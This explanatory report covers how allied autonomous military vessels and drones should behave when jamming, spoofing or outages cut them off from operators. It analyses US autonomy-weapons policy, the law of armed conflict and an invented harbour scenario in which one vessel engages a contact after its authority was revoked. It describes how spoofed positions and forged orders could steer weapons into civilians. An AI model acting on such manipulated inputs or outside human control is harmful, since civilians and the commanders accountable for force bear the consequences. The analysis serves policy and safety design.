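# Designing allied AI systems to coordinate under degraded communications without losing human control

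## What it means for allied AI systems to lose contact

Armed forces use uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles to scout, carry supplies, stand guard and attack. Most of these systems depend on a radio or satellite link to a human operator, though onboard software now does part of the operator's work, such as steering, recognising objects in camera images and, in some weapons, guiding the last stretch of an attack. When allied countries run such systems together, the links also carry sightings, plans and orders between their systems. Losing contact means that some or all of the traffic on these links stops, arrives late or can no longer be trusted.

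Military planners increasingly treat lost or degraded contact as normal. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Daniels (2026) advises US forces to presume that most future operations will have poor or no connectivity. Daniels also warns that the technology is advancing faster than the authorities, testing and training that troops would need to trust it.

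Communications are degraded when links are slow, intermittent, partly broken or untrustworthy, whether or not an enemy is the cause. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Command, Control, and Communications (C3) Modernization Strategy*, written for 2020 to 2025, distinguishes contested radio spectrum, where an adversary interferes on purpose, from congested spectrum, where too many users transmit at once (as in a busy port on any working day), and from spectrum constrained by physics or regulation.

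### How links fail

Delay is the mildest case because every message still arrives. If the lag is 30 seconds each way, a commander ashore sees an approaching boat where it was 30 seconds ago, and an order sent immediately reaches the patrol vessel a minute after its camera took the picture. A boat travelling at 30 knots covers half a nautical mile in that minute. The commander can still assign or cancel a task, but can no longer correct its fine details.

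An intermittent link works only some of the time, so a commander can't be sure an order has arrived, since the acknowledgement can be lost as easily as the order. Citing internal Navy documents, Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) reports that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, struggled to hold a steady connection during US Navy tests in April 2025 that ran several uncrewed boats and flying drones together. Controlling them all required more data than Starlink could handle.

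A partition splits a network into groups that can communicate internally but not with each other. Each group can appear to be working normally, with messages arriving and positions updating. But the commander no longer has a single shared picture of the situation. There are now two or more, and they diverge further with every sighting and decision. Among allies, a partition can also leave one country's vessel in a group made up mostly of another country's vessels, cut off from its own operators.

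When communications are denied, no usable link remains. Ukrainian units that relied on Starlink alone experienced this on the night of 24 July 2025. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025) reports that the service went down along the entire front for about two and a half hours, and that crews flew combat missions without a video feed. A software failure inside the company caused the outage, but whatever the cause, a commander with no second link can neither see what is happening nor give orders.

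With deceptive signals, by contrast, the link appears to work. The best-known form is spoofing, in which an enemy transmits false coordinates to a navigation receiver. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, describes why spoofing is spreading. Newer Russian satellite-navigation antennas largely resist plain jamming, which drowns a signal in noise, so forces trying to disrupt them have to use false coordinates and corrupted data instead. A commander notices when communications go silent, but a forged position report or order may go unnoticed, which lets the enemy act with the commander's authority.

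### Command outlasts the link

The Department of Defense's strategy defines command and control as a single concept, "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces assigned to a mission, and says it requires assured communications. There is little reason to distinguish command from control in ordinary conditions, but a communications outage separates them.

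Command is the right to decide what a force must do and may not do, together with responsibility for the result. Control is the means to direct and correct the force, such as a video feed, an operator's console, or a message that halts a vessel halfway through a manoeuvre. According to The Cipher Brief column *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command and all responsibility for the mission. This is one columnist's formulation, not doctrine, but it fits what happens when radio contact is lost.

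Jamming takes away a commander's control of a system because orders and information about the situation travel over the link. The commander still has command, which comes from being appointed by a government or an alliance. An order the commander gives during an outage is therefore valid even if nobody receives it. A system that keeps operating while the link is down is acting on permission it received before the break, and it does not gain the commander's right to decide anything new.

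Ships and patrols operated out of contact long before computers. Armies developed a doctrine for this, called mission command, in which commanders state the purpose and limits of a task and let subordinates decide how to carry it out. But a human subordinate can notice that an order is out of date and depart from it, and, unlike an AI system, can be tried in court for that choice.

### Why forces build systems that carry on

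Most of the public evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports that jamming devices are now ubiquitous at the front and that interference has brought down countless drones on both sides before they reached their targets. A jammer near the target is enough to defeat a drone that needs its pilot until the final second. Both armies have responded by automating some of the pilot's work on board the drone. The drones in the article lock onto the image of a target and can continue towards it after the pilot loses contact. One Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, described hitting an apparent Russian tank from 20 kilometres away and said the attack would have had no chance of succeeding without this help.

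The handover is usually short. Kostiuk and colleagues place it in the last few hundred metres of an attack, where jamming or terrain often cuts the link. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, give the example of Ukraine's TFL-1, which can operate on its own if the data link fails after a human has chosen the target.

Longer losses of contact have also been reported. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck Russian airfields, and Janes, the defence publisher, quotes Ukraine's security service as saying that some of them lost signal in flight and used artificial intelligence to continue the mission along a preplanned route. The warhead then detonated automatically on contact with a designated target. This account comes from the service that ran the operation, and it doesn't specify how many drones lost signal.

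A fibre-optic cable can keep the human connected instead. Both sides fly drones that trail one, so there is no radio link to jam. Kostiuk and colleagues give a range of 10 to 25 kilometres for the Russian versions, with some reports of 50 or even 65. The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control. It is also much better suited to a one-way flight than to a boat patrolling among other boats' propellers.

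Ukraine's stated position is that a human must make any decision to strike. The interviews and open sources behind *Mapping the MilTech War* support this as a description of practice up to early 2026. Software sped up navigation, tracking and data sorting, while human operators kept the lethal decisions. But the guidance system already does some of the work of determining exactly what the drone hits. Mex said that it has been trained on cars, motorcycles and other objects, and that it adjusts to a car once the pilot has set a mark during the approach. Industry figures told Reuters that such software often still needs improvement and that its performance depends on battlefield conditions. The policy may also not last long. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield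 as soon as next year.

The case for systems that keep operating without contact is strong where jamming is heavy, but most of the Ukrainian evidence comes from attacks in which a human chose the target, or planned the route to it, before the link failed. A vessel on guard may have to judge boats that appear only after it has lost contact with its operator. Success at finishing a chosen attack is weak evidence that a machine can be left to make that judgment. US policy defines semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons using roughly this distinction.

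### Stopping, returning or waiting

A cautious designer can have the system do less when the link drops, most simply by stopping. In August 2025, a global Starlink outage left two dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats idle off the California coast for almost an hour, as Marine Link reports. That outage only delayed a test, but if the boats had been defending a port, an attacker could have used the time. A stopped boat is also an obstacle. During another Navy test off California, in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and a second ran into its side and vaulted over the deck, as Jeans reported for Reuters. The cause was a software glitch rather than a lost link, but a boat that stops in traffic for any reason presents the same hazard.

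An uncrewed boat can also keep moving after its operators lose control of it. On the afternoon of 4 June 2026, Ukraine lost communications with four Sargan-3000 naval drones near Sevastopol, around 250 kilometres from the Romanian coast, and could not restore them. *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones* (Marica, 2026) gives suspected Russian electronic warfare as the cause. The next morning, one of the four exploded in Constanța, Romania's largest port, some 500 metres from an oil terminal, according to Marine Link's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Ukraine had warned Romania, and the authorities evacuated the port and cleared more than 1,000 people from beaches. Helicopters searched for more drones because officials could not rule out that others were on the way, according to ABC News' *A maritime drone explodes at a Romanian Black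 Sea port* (2026).

The boat's engine was probably running for at least part of the way, although Ukraine's navy described the boat as drifting. To cover 250 kilometres between one afternoon and the next morning, it had to average more than 10 kilometres an hour, much faster than a sea current is likely to carry it. If so, it was a weapon under power with no one directing it. It ended up in the harbour of a NATO country that was not a party to the war. Engineers have to build and test stopping like any other behaviour.

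Returning to base avoids leaving a stray weapon at sea, provided the vessel can find its way. The jamming that cut off its orders may well have blocked satellite navigation too, and spoofing can send it somewhere else. Even when navigation works, if every vessel in a guard force goes home when the link drops, an enemy can clear the approaches by switching on a jammer.

Waiting means staying on station, watching and recording, and using no force until contact returns. An attacker can often wait with little harm. During the July 2025 Starlink outage, one Ukrainian drone commander postponed several combat missions, Polskie Radio reported. A defender has less freedom to wait, because the attacker chooses when to strike. A boat at 30 knots covers 20 nautical miles in 40 minutes, and a vessel that only watches will record the attack without stopping it.

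### The harbour guard

In this invented case, two allied nations, A and B, guard a harbour against uncrewed attack boats. Nation A provides three uncrewed vessels (A1, A2 and A3), and nation B provides two (B1 and B2). A joint command post ashore directs all five. Together they may make at most six defensive engagements, and only against uncrewed craft. Nation B also forbids its vessels to engage without a B operator, and the B operators work ashore.

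Jamming starts at 10:00 and lasts 40 minutes. It cuts the vessels off from the shore and splits them into two groups, {A1, A2, B1} and {A3, B2}.

| Time | Event | Where the information was |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Jamming cuts off the shore and splits the vessels | Each group could see only its own side |
| 10:12 | A3 logs contact 7 as civilian | In the group {A3, B2} |
| 10:20 | The shore revokes the authority to engage, because a civilian rescue craft is approaching | Ashore only; no vessel received it |
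| 10:25 | A1 engages contact 7 | In the group {A1, A2, B1} |
| 10:40 | Jamming ends | Still in three places, until the records meet |

At 10:25, A1 was still acting on the permission in force at 10:00. It had not received A3's 10:12 log entry or the shore's 10:20 order. The order was properly issued but changed nothing on the water. Neither group could check how many of the six engagements the other had used.

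The facts are incomplete, as they would be after a real incident. They do not establish whether A3 classified contact 7 correctly or whether contact 7 was the rescue craft. If people were aboard, the engagement breached a limit that had applied to A1 since before the jamming began, regardless of the revocation. If contact 7 was an attack boat that A3 had misread, A1 defended the harbour under an authority that the shore had already withdrawn.

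Before any vessel leaves the quay, a designer has to decide what each of the five may do while out of contact with the shore. The designer also has to decide which record to accept once contact returns, when A1, A3 and the shore each hold a different record of the same 40 minutes.

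## Checking what law and policy allow a weapon to do out of contact

Whether A1 was allowed to fire at 10:25 depends on its government's policy on autonomous weapons and on the law of armed conflict, which applies whatever a government calls its weapons. The US Department of Defense issued a detailed public policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. The directive binds only American forces, but it covers what a weapon may do alone, and the two versions differ on this.

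### The lost-communications rule of 2012

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. Designers had to make sure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" such a weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select and engage a target that no authorised operator had selected beforehand. An administrative update in 2017 left the rule in place.

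Its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no such sentence. It mentions degraded communications only in the glossary, as one cause of weapon failure alongside jamming, spoofing and human error. The same entry adds a new qualification that designers must reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, and need not seek the lowest possible risk by building a weapon that never engages.

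On paper, the 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers most of what the old rule covered. Such a weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A boat whose software starts choosing targets when the boat loses radio contact does not fit that description. A weapon that its makers intend to work autonomously in any mode counts as autonomous for the purpose of approval, even if it waits for an operator the rest of the time. The old rule also allowed exceptions, since senior officials could approve a weapon that did not meet it under the 2012 text, just as they can approve an autonomous weapon under the 2023 text.

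The 2012 rule concerned the weapon's behaviour when the link fails, which a tester can check by cutting the link, while the 2023 definition depends on what the weapon's makers intended. Suppose an operator selects an attack boat and the link drops. The boat passes behind a ferry, and A1's tracking software unintentionally picks up a fishing boat on the other side instead. Under the 2012 rule, the designer would arguably have broken a specific requirement. Under the 2023 definition, the weapon is still semi-autonomous, and the mistake comes under the general duty to keep failures rare and limited.

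The newer text defines target selection more strictly. Its glossary defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, and excludes a general class or type of target. An order to engage any uncrewed attack boat in the approaches therefore doesn't count as an operator selecting a target.

A flotilla selected as a specific target can stop being one if its boats scatter. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, they arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection, and it becomes unclear whether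 the commander who approved the attack answers for a mistake. Boats in a harbour would pose the same problem, with civilian traffic mixed in. The department has not published an answer, but the sensible reading is that A1 may pursue the members of a selected flotilla for as long as it can keep track of each one. If it loses them and finds similar boats by type, it is choosing targets from a class.

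A weapon's hardware doesn't determine its category either. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril could plausibly carry out a whole attack alone, yet their operators reportedly make the final decision on each target. Some analysts concluded that the Turkish Kargu-2 had worked as a fully autonomous weapon in Libya's civil war because it engaged convoys and retreating forces without a data connection. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this. A software setting can move a vessel from one category to the other, and during an outage nobody ashore can see which setting is active.

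| Point | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No separate rule; only the definition of "semi-autonomous" applies |
| A weapon that cannot keep within its limits | Ends the engagement or seeks operator input; the only limit named is time | Ends the engagement or obtains operator input; limits cover time, area and other constraints |
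| Supervised autonomous defence without senior review | Crewed installations and platforms, never with people as targets | Also uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and networked defence; only materiel as targets |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group; a class or type does not count |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | Waiver clause has no such exception |

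### When no operator can answer

Both texts have a rule for a weapon that can't complete an attack within its permitted limits. In the Department of Defense's 2023 version, a weapon must complete an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". This is stricter than the 2012 version, which used "seek" instead of "obtain". A jammed vessel can seek input by transmitting a request, but it obtains input only when an answer arrives, so under the 2023 wording it must end the engagement if the link is down.

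Losing contact does not by itself trigger the rule, though. At 10:25 a vessel could be out of contact with everyone but still within its patrol area, its permitted hours and every other limit, and the directive would allow it to carry on. A commander who wants the weapon to stop when it loses contact has to make contact one of the limits, for example by ordering A1 to engage only if it has heard from the shore in the past five minutes.

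The rule also applies only to an engagement, a term the department doesn't define, and not to the patrol during which it occurs. A1 could break off one attack and begin another ten minutes later if the second fell within its limits. A vessel that rams its target can turn away until the last moment, but gunfire can't be recalled, so in practice the decision to stop has to come before A1 fires.

A vessel must also have an accurate position to stay within its limits. A spoofed navigation receiver can show A1 inside its area when it is a mile outside, and the rule would then permit an engagement that the commander meant to exclude. The department now seems to promise less about such cases. In 2012 it wrote that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons behaved as required, but in 2023 it wrote that these measures would "provide sufficient confidence" that they did.

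### Who has to approve an autonomous mode

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon keeps within its limits or stops, that the plan for using it accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Approval for one setting doesn't carry over to a very different one, and a substantial change to the mission, the targets, the algorithms or the enemy's expected countermeasures requires a new review. A weapon approved for a quiet harbour may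 therefore need another review before it is used where communications are jammed.

Many weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as some forms of jamming) against materiel, meaning equipment and not people. The exemptions that matter for a harbour guard cover operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select their own targets while an operator watches and can step in. Under one exemption, these may engage materiel to protect an installation with people in it against an attack that leaves little time to respond or arrives in overwhelming numbers. The weapon does not have to be at the installation, because the exemption includes networked defence, in which sensors and weapons in different places work together. Another exemption, added in 2023, lets such weapons defend uncrewed vessels on operations,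 even if the attack is neither urgent nor massed.

A1 looks like a candidate for both until the link drops. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon by the operator's ability to intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". Its definition of failure includes communications degradation and jamming. Under these definitions, a weapon that operators can stop only by radio does not qualify once an enemy jams the radio. A manufacturer could reply that the definition concerns what a weapon is "designed to provide", and that A1 is designed to provide supervision whenever communication is possible. That reply is weak if the vessel's owners expect it to work under jamming, because they know beforehand that the supervision will fail.

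No published ruling settles the point. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. A cautious programme would either submit the out-of-contact mode for senior review or limit the vessel, when the link fails, to targets an operator has already selected. The 2012 sentence required the second option.

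When there is an urgent military need, any of the officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. In 2012 a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews. The waiver clause doesn't extend to that paragraph or to the rule on ending an engagement, so a waiver removes the senior officials' check without changing the designer's duties.

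Outside reactions to the 2023 rewrite differed more on whether it went far enough than on what it said. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite clarified the process without imposing major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that it did not radically change the policy, and for that reason called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

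### The new version and the bills in Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version, though the department may have issued a newer one without releasing it. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters, and some of the rules on autonomy could end up there.

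The memorandum requires that the AI systems national security agencies adopt be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. Between 10:00 and 10:40, nobody ashore could monitor A1 or correct it. Perhaps a vessel satisfies the requirement if its design allows control in normal conditions. If not, the administration has ordered its forces to adopt AI faster under a standard that no vessel can meet while cut off from its operators.

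CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the yearly review puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The policy could go through five versions during the five years it takes to build a vessel, which is a good reason to keep the vessel's out-of-contact permissions in settings that a government can change without rebuilding it.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego's office (2026) sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the rewrite. Gallego asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, what protects civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the department had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. He also raised the danger that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into harming an ally's people so that the ally restricts American bases or overflight, which a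 review of the weapon alone would miss. In the harbour guard example, an enemy who could not get an attack boat past the five vessels might do more damage with one forged position report that led A1 to hit a ferry belonging to nation B.

Congress has been working on its own rules in the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The text that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would write the directive's review process into law and require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*) trace the responsibility requirement to a provision from Senator Mark Kelly.

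The committee was more specific than the department has been. Under its text, systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, send their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. During the 40 minutes of jamming, A1 could have met only the record-keeping requirement on its own. A final law would need to make clear whether the requirements apply only while a weapon is in contact or forbid weapons that fight out of contact.

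The House committee's version is less detailed. It instructs the department to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves more to the department's discretion. In the summer, Liang was uncertain whether the Senate language would reach final passage. The autonomy provisions were apparently still not law at the end of November, since a Pentagon memo from that week treats the passage of related legislation in the same Senate bill as uncertain.

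US Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, is a planned headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command in statute, but the memo's signatories wrote that the defense secretary could delegate available authorities if Congress does not act.

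The "service-like authorities" Hegseth wants for the command matter most for a weapon out of contact. The 2023 directive mostly divides responsibility between the military services, which design and test weapons, and combatant commanders, who use them within approved limits. Special Operations Command already does both. A command with both roles could correct a bad lost-link setting quickly, since the people who see it fail at sea would answer to the same commander as the people who wrote it. It would also lose some of the independence that comes from one organisation deciding whether to accept another's work. The mission statement Vincent quotes covers building unmanned capabilities rapidly and at low cost, but not how they should behave when communications fail.

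### Cancelling an attack when the facts change

The law of armed conflict changes more slowly than American policy, which can change every year, and it covers defensive as well as offensive fire. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary "whether in offence or in defence". Its Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that civilian losses would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

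The United States never ratified the protocol. But in the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation with a formal role under the Geneva Conventions, customary law binds everyone to do everything feasible to fulfil the duty to cancel. The protocol's detailed rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land. For fighting between vessels, it requires "all reasonable precautions". The San Remo Manual, a restatement of naval law that experts completed in 1994, includes a duty to cancel or suspend an attack once excessive civilian harm becomes apparent. The Second Geneva Convention separately protects small coastal rescue craft, as far as operations permit. A harbour guard that can hit rescue craft, ferries and the quay behind them should plan for the strictest of these rules.

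The facts have to become apparent to someone, which is difficult out of contact. Neither warning about civilians, the one in A3's log or the one ashore, reached A1. A1 has no legal duties in any case, since the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual takes the view that the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons. The duty therefore fell on the people ashore who knew about the rescue craft, and revoking A1's authority was probably all they could feasibly do.

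That moves the legal question back to the people who sent A1 out. Choosing a weapon is itself one of the precautions, and a commander who expects jamming knows that cancelling the attack may become impossible. Forces have always used weapons they cannot recall, such as shells and many torpedoes, and nobody argues that this makes them unlawful. But a shell is in the air for a minute or two at most, on its way to a target or an area that a person chose. A1 fired 25 minutes after anyone could last have corrected it. In that time a boat at 30 knots covers 12.5 nautical miles, and a slow launch at 8 knots covers more than three. Most of the small craft near the harbour at 10:25 could have arrived after the commander stopped receiving information about it.

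A commander can respond by allowing less time, by choosing an area that civilians rarely enter, or by equipping the weapon to detect some of the facts that would require a person to cancel the attack. A1's camera might detect people on deck or the markings of a rescue service, and its receiver might pick up the identification signal that many civilian vessels transmit. If A1 broke off the attack on such a sign, it would be carrying out a decision that a human made in advance. But a commander can't list beforehand every fact that might make an attack excessive, and an enemy who learns which signs are on the list can imitate them. Still, if the camera recorded people waving and nobody had programmed the vessel to react, a court would have reason to ask whether the force had taken every feasible precaution.

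### Human control and human judgment

Governments disagree about whether existing law is enough. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended new binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and ban the use of any autonomous weapon against people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on targets, duration, area and scale, use only where civilians are absent, and human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. The harbour guard meets the limit on targets because its targets are uncrewed boats. It has more difficulty meeting the requirements on civilians and supervision, because a working harbour is full of civilians and jamming prevents timely intervention.

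More than 100 states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, favour a treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners argue that a machine should not decide who dies and that victims would struggle to hold anyone responsible. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), published in March as diplomats met in Geneva, cited a dispute in Washington as evidence that voluntary restraint would fail. The AI company Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had rejected that restriction.

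Russia, India, Israel and the United States have resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Their diplomats have argued that existing law covers these weapons, that definitions written now would become outdated, and that more precise weapons might spare civilians. But in December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for more talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

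Negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and incendiaries. States decide by consensus, so one objector can block a text that most states support. They had asked an expert group to draft elements of an instrument in time for a review conference scheduled for November 2026. In July, Just Security reported that the main goals had not been met, in large part because governments still could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Even a protocol adopted in November would not bind any state immediately, because a new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have consented to it. For now, designers have to work from existing law and national policy.

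Much of the argument centres on two phrases. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many supporters of a treaty have adopted it. The phrase focuses on the particular attack, and is usually read to mean that a person must know enough about the target and its surroundings, and have enough power to intervene, for the decision to be theirs. The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", doesn't require an operator to be in constant control. A commander can exercise the judgment early, when choosing the weapon, the area and the kind of target.

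Neither phrase has an agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that theirs was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the surroundings. Some flexibility makes sense, since a gun that shoots down missiles a few seconds from a ship can't wait for a person to consider each one. But a standard that adjusts to every circumstance is hard to fail, and a designer can't test a vessel against it. "Meaningful" is nearly as vague, and some of its supporters accept limits on time, area and target as a form of control.

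A human can influence an engagement during an outage only by acting before the link drops. Under the American standard, a commander who set careful limits for A1 at 09:55 has exercised judgment, and that judgment covers the later engagement. Under a strict reading of meaningful control, it doesn't, because no human knew that contact 7 existed. The case for the stricter reading gets stronger the longer the outage lasts. The commander's judgment still fits conditions in the harbour fairly well at 10:01, but it may not fit them at all by 10:25.

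The focus on a single weapon may be too narrow. A1 is in a group with A2 and B1, and any of the three might detect a boat, label it or fire at it. CSIS argues for treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a single weapon system. Otherwise each vessel could pass as semi-autonomous because another vessel's software had selected the target.

### The rules applied to A1

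Suppose nation A follows the 2023 directive. If an operator had selected contact 7 before 10:00, A1 was acting as a semi-autonomous weapon and needed no senior review. It only had to ensure that the boat it hit was the one the operator had chosen. But the earliest record of contact 7 is A3's log entry at 10:12, when no operator could reach either group. If contact 7 first appeared during the jamming, A1 chose the target itself, because the standing order to engage only uncrewed craft describes a class of targets and does not select a particular one. In that case, A1 was acting as an autonomous weapon without working supervision and, on the cautious reading, outside the exemptions for defence. Nation A would have needed either a waiver or both senior approvals, covering operation under jamming.

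The ceiling of six engagements is one of the limits the commander intended, so a weapon that would exceed it must stop or obtain input. But A1 couldn't tell whether it was within the ceiling without the other group's count, and the directive has no rule for that case. The safe course was to hold fire, unless A1 had received a share of the six from shore before communications broke.

Under the law of armed conflict, A1's classification of contact 7 matters less than how its commander prepared for a mistake. If contact 7 was the rescue craft, investigators would ask what the commander knew about civilian traffic, why the permission was still in effect 25 minutes into an outage, and whether A1 could recognise a rescue vessel. The answers could determine whether the engagement was a tragic error or a violation.

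If contact 7 was an attack boat, A1 probably broke no rule on attacks. It may still have carried out what the Department of Defense calls an unintended engagement, which is force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. From 10:20 the commander intended no targets. The result might therefore count as a failure under the department's definition even if A1 identified the boat correctly, stayed within every limit it had received and saved the harbour.

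## Stating the mission so that a machine can act on it without new orders

At 10:20, when the command post withdrew the authority to engage, A1 still had only the order it had received before 10:00. Its next action depended on how fully that order stated the commander's purpose. Armies have faced the same problem with human subordinates for more than 150 years, and most Western forces now address it through mission command.

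### From Prussia to the US Army

Mission command is the usual English name for *Auftragstaktik*, a German term for leading by task and purpose. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces it to Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena. Prussian reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff, and needed the authority to act on what they saw. Commanders came to set a goal, a time frame and the resources, and subordinates planned the rest. The German army wrote this method into its regulations in 1888.

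Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* dates the start of the method to 1858, when Prince William, Prussia's new regent, told his generals to stop intervening too early in their subordinates' work. The reforms after Jena had prepared the ground. Opponents, called normal-tacticians, wanted binding drills because they feared that complicated infantry attacks would break down if each officer improvised. They lost the argument over the 1888 manual, but officers kept disputing the point into the next century.

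German officers also delegated less consistently than their reputation suggests. According to an article on Task & Purpose, mission command in the German army of 1914 to 1918 was a fiction above the lowest levels. For the Second World War, Stahel relies on the historian Marco Sigg, who found almost the reverse. Junior officers rarely acted independently, and the head of training for a reserve army in 1944 put departures from orders at 5 per cent. Some senior generals pursued their own plans and claimed to be following orders "to destroy the enemy".

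### Philosophy or poor communications

Critics and admirers of mission command disagree about why armies delegated decisions. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, call it a legacy of a time when commanders could not send explicit orders throughout a battle. They would give each decision to whoever understands the situation best and can act in time. That person may be a staff officer far from the front. Some historical evidence supports their explanation. Between the world wars, some German officers argued that radio had reduced the need for independence, and Sigg attributes the scarcity of independent action in the divisions he studied partly to better communications. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a prediction that mission command would die with "the last non-digital company command".

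Admirers of mission command see it as a culture that officers acquire through education. The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* takes this view, and the 1858 order supports it. The regent complained that interference spoiled officers' pleasure in their work and kept them from learning independence, and this would have been true even with perfect communications.

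One account explains why delegation was necessary, which was poor communications, and the other explains why it worked, which was a shared culture. Jamming in the harbour makes delegation necessary again, and Hill and Niemi accept that it suits a force cut off from its superiors. But A1 has not had the years of common training that taught Prussian officers what their superiors would want.

Lythgoe (2020) argues in *Beyond Auftragstaktik* that shared intent coordinates even well-trained units only while events resemble what everyone pictured beforehand. In 1956, Israeli brigades fought in the Sinai with little more than mission orders and their commander's intent. Some succeeded, but they did not support one another and often fired on their own side. In the 1967 war, the Israelis coordinated brigades more closely from above, with far better results. Lythgoe also argues that the German crossing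 of the Meuse in 1940, a famous case of initiative, depended on detailed planning and rehearsal. Commanders who expect jamming therefore have to do more of the coordinating before it starts.

### What the seven principles presuppose

The Army bases mission command on seven principles. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) presents principles from several Western armies alongside security scholar Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of whether each applies to machines. Bunker answered yes for competence and risk acceptance, no for mutual trust, and "yes and no" for the other four.

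*Competence* lets a commander predict how a subordinate will handle an unfamiliar task. A sailor who can dock a boat in a gale can usually dock it in a calm, but AI competence is less even. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander therefore can't infer much about how A1 will treat a rescue launch from its good record against attack boats, and someone has to test it on both.

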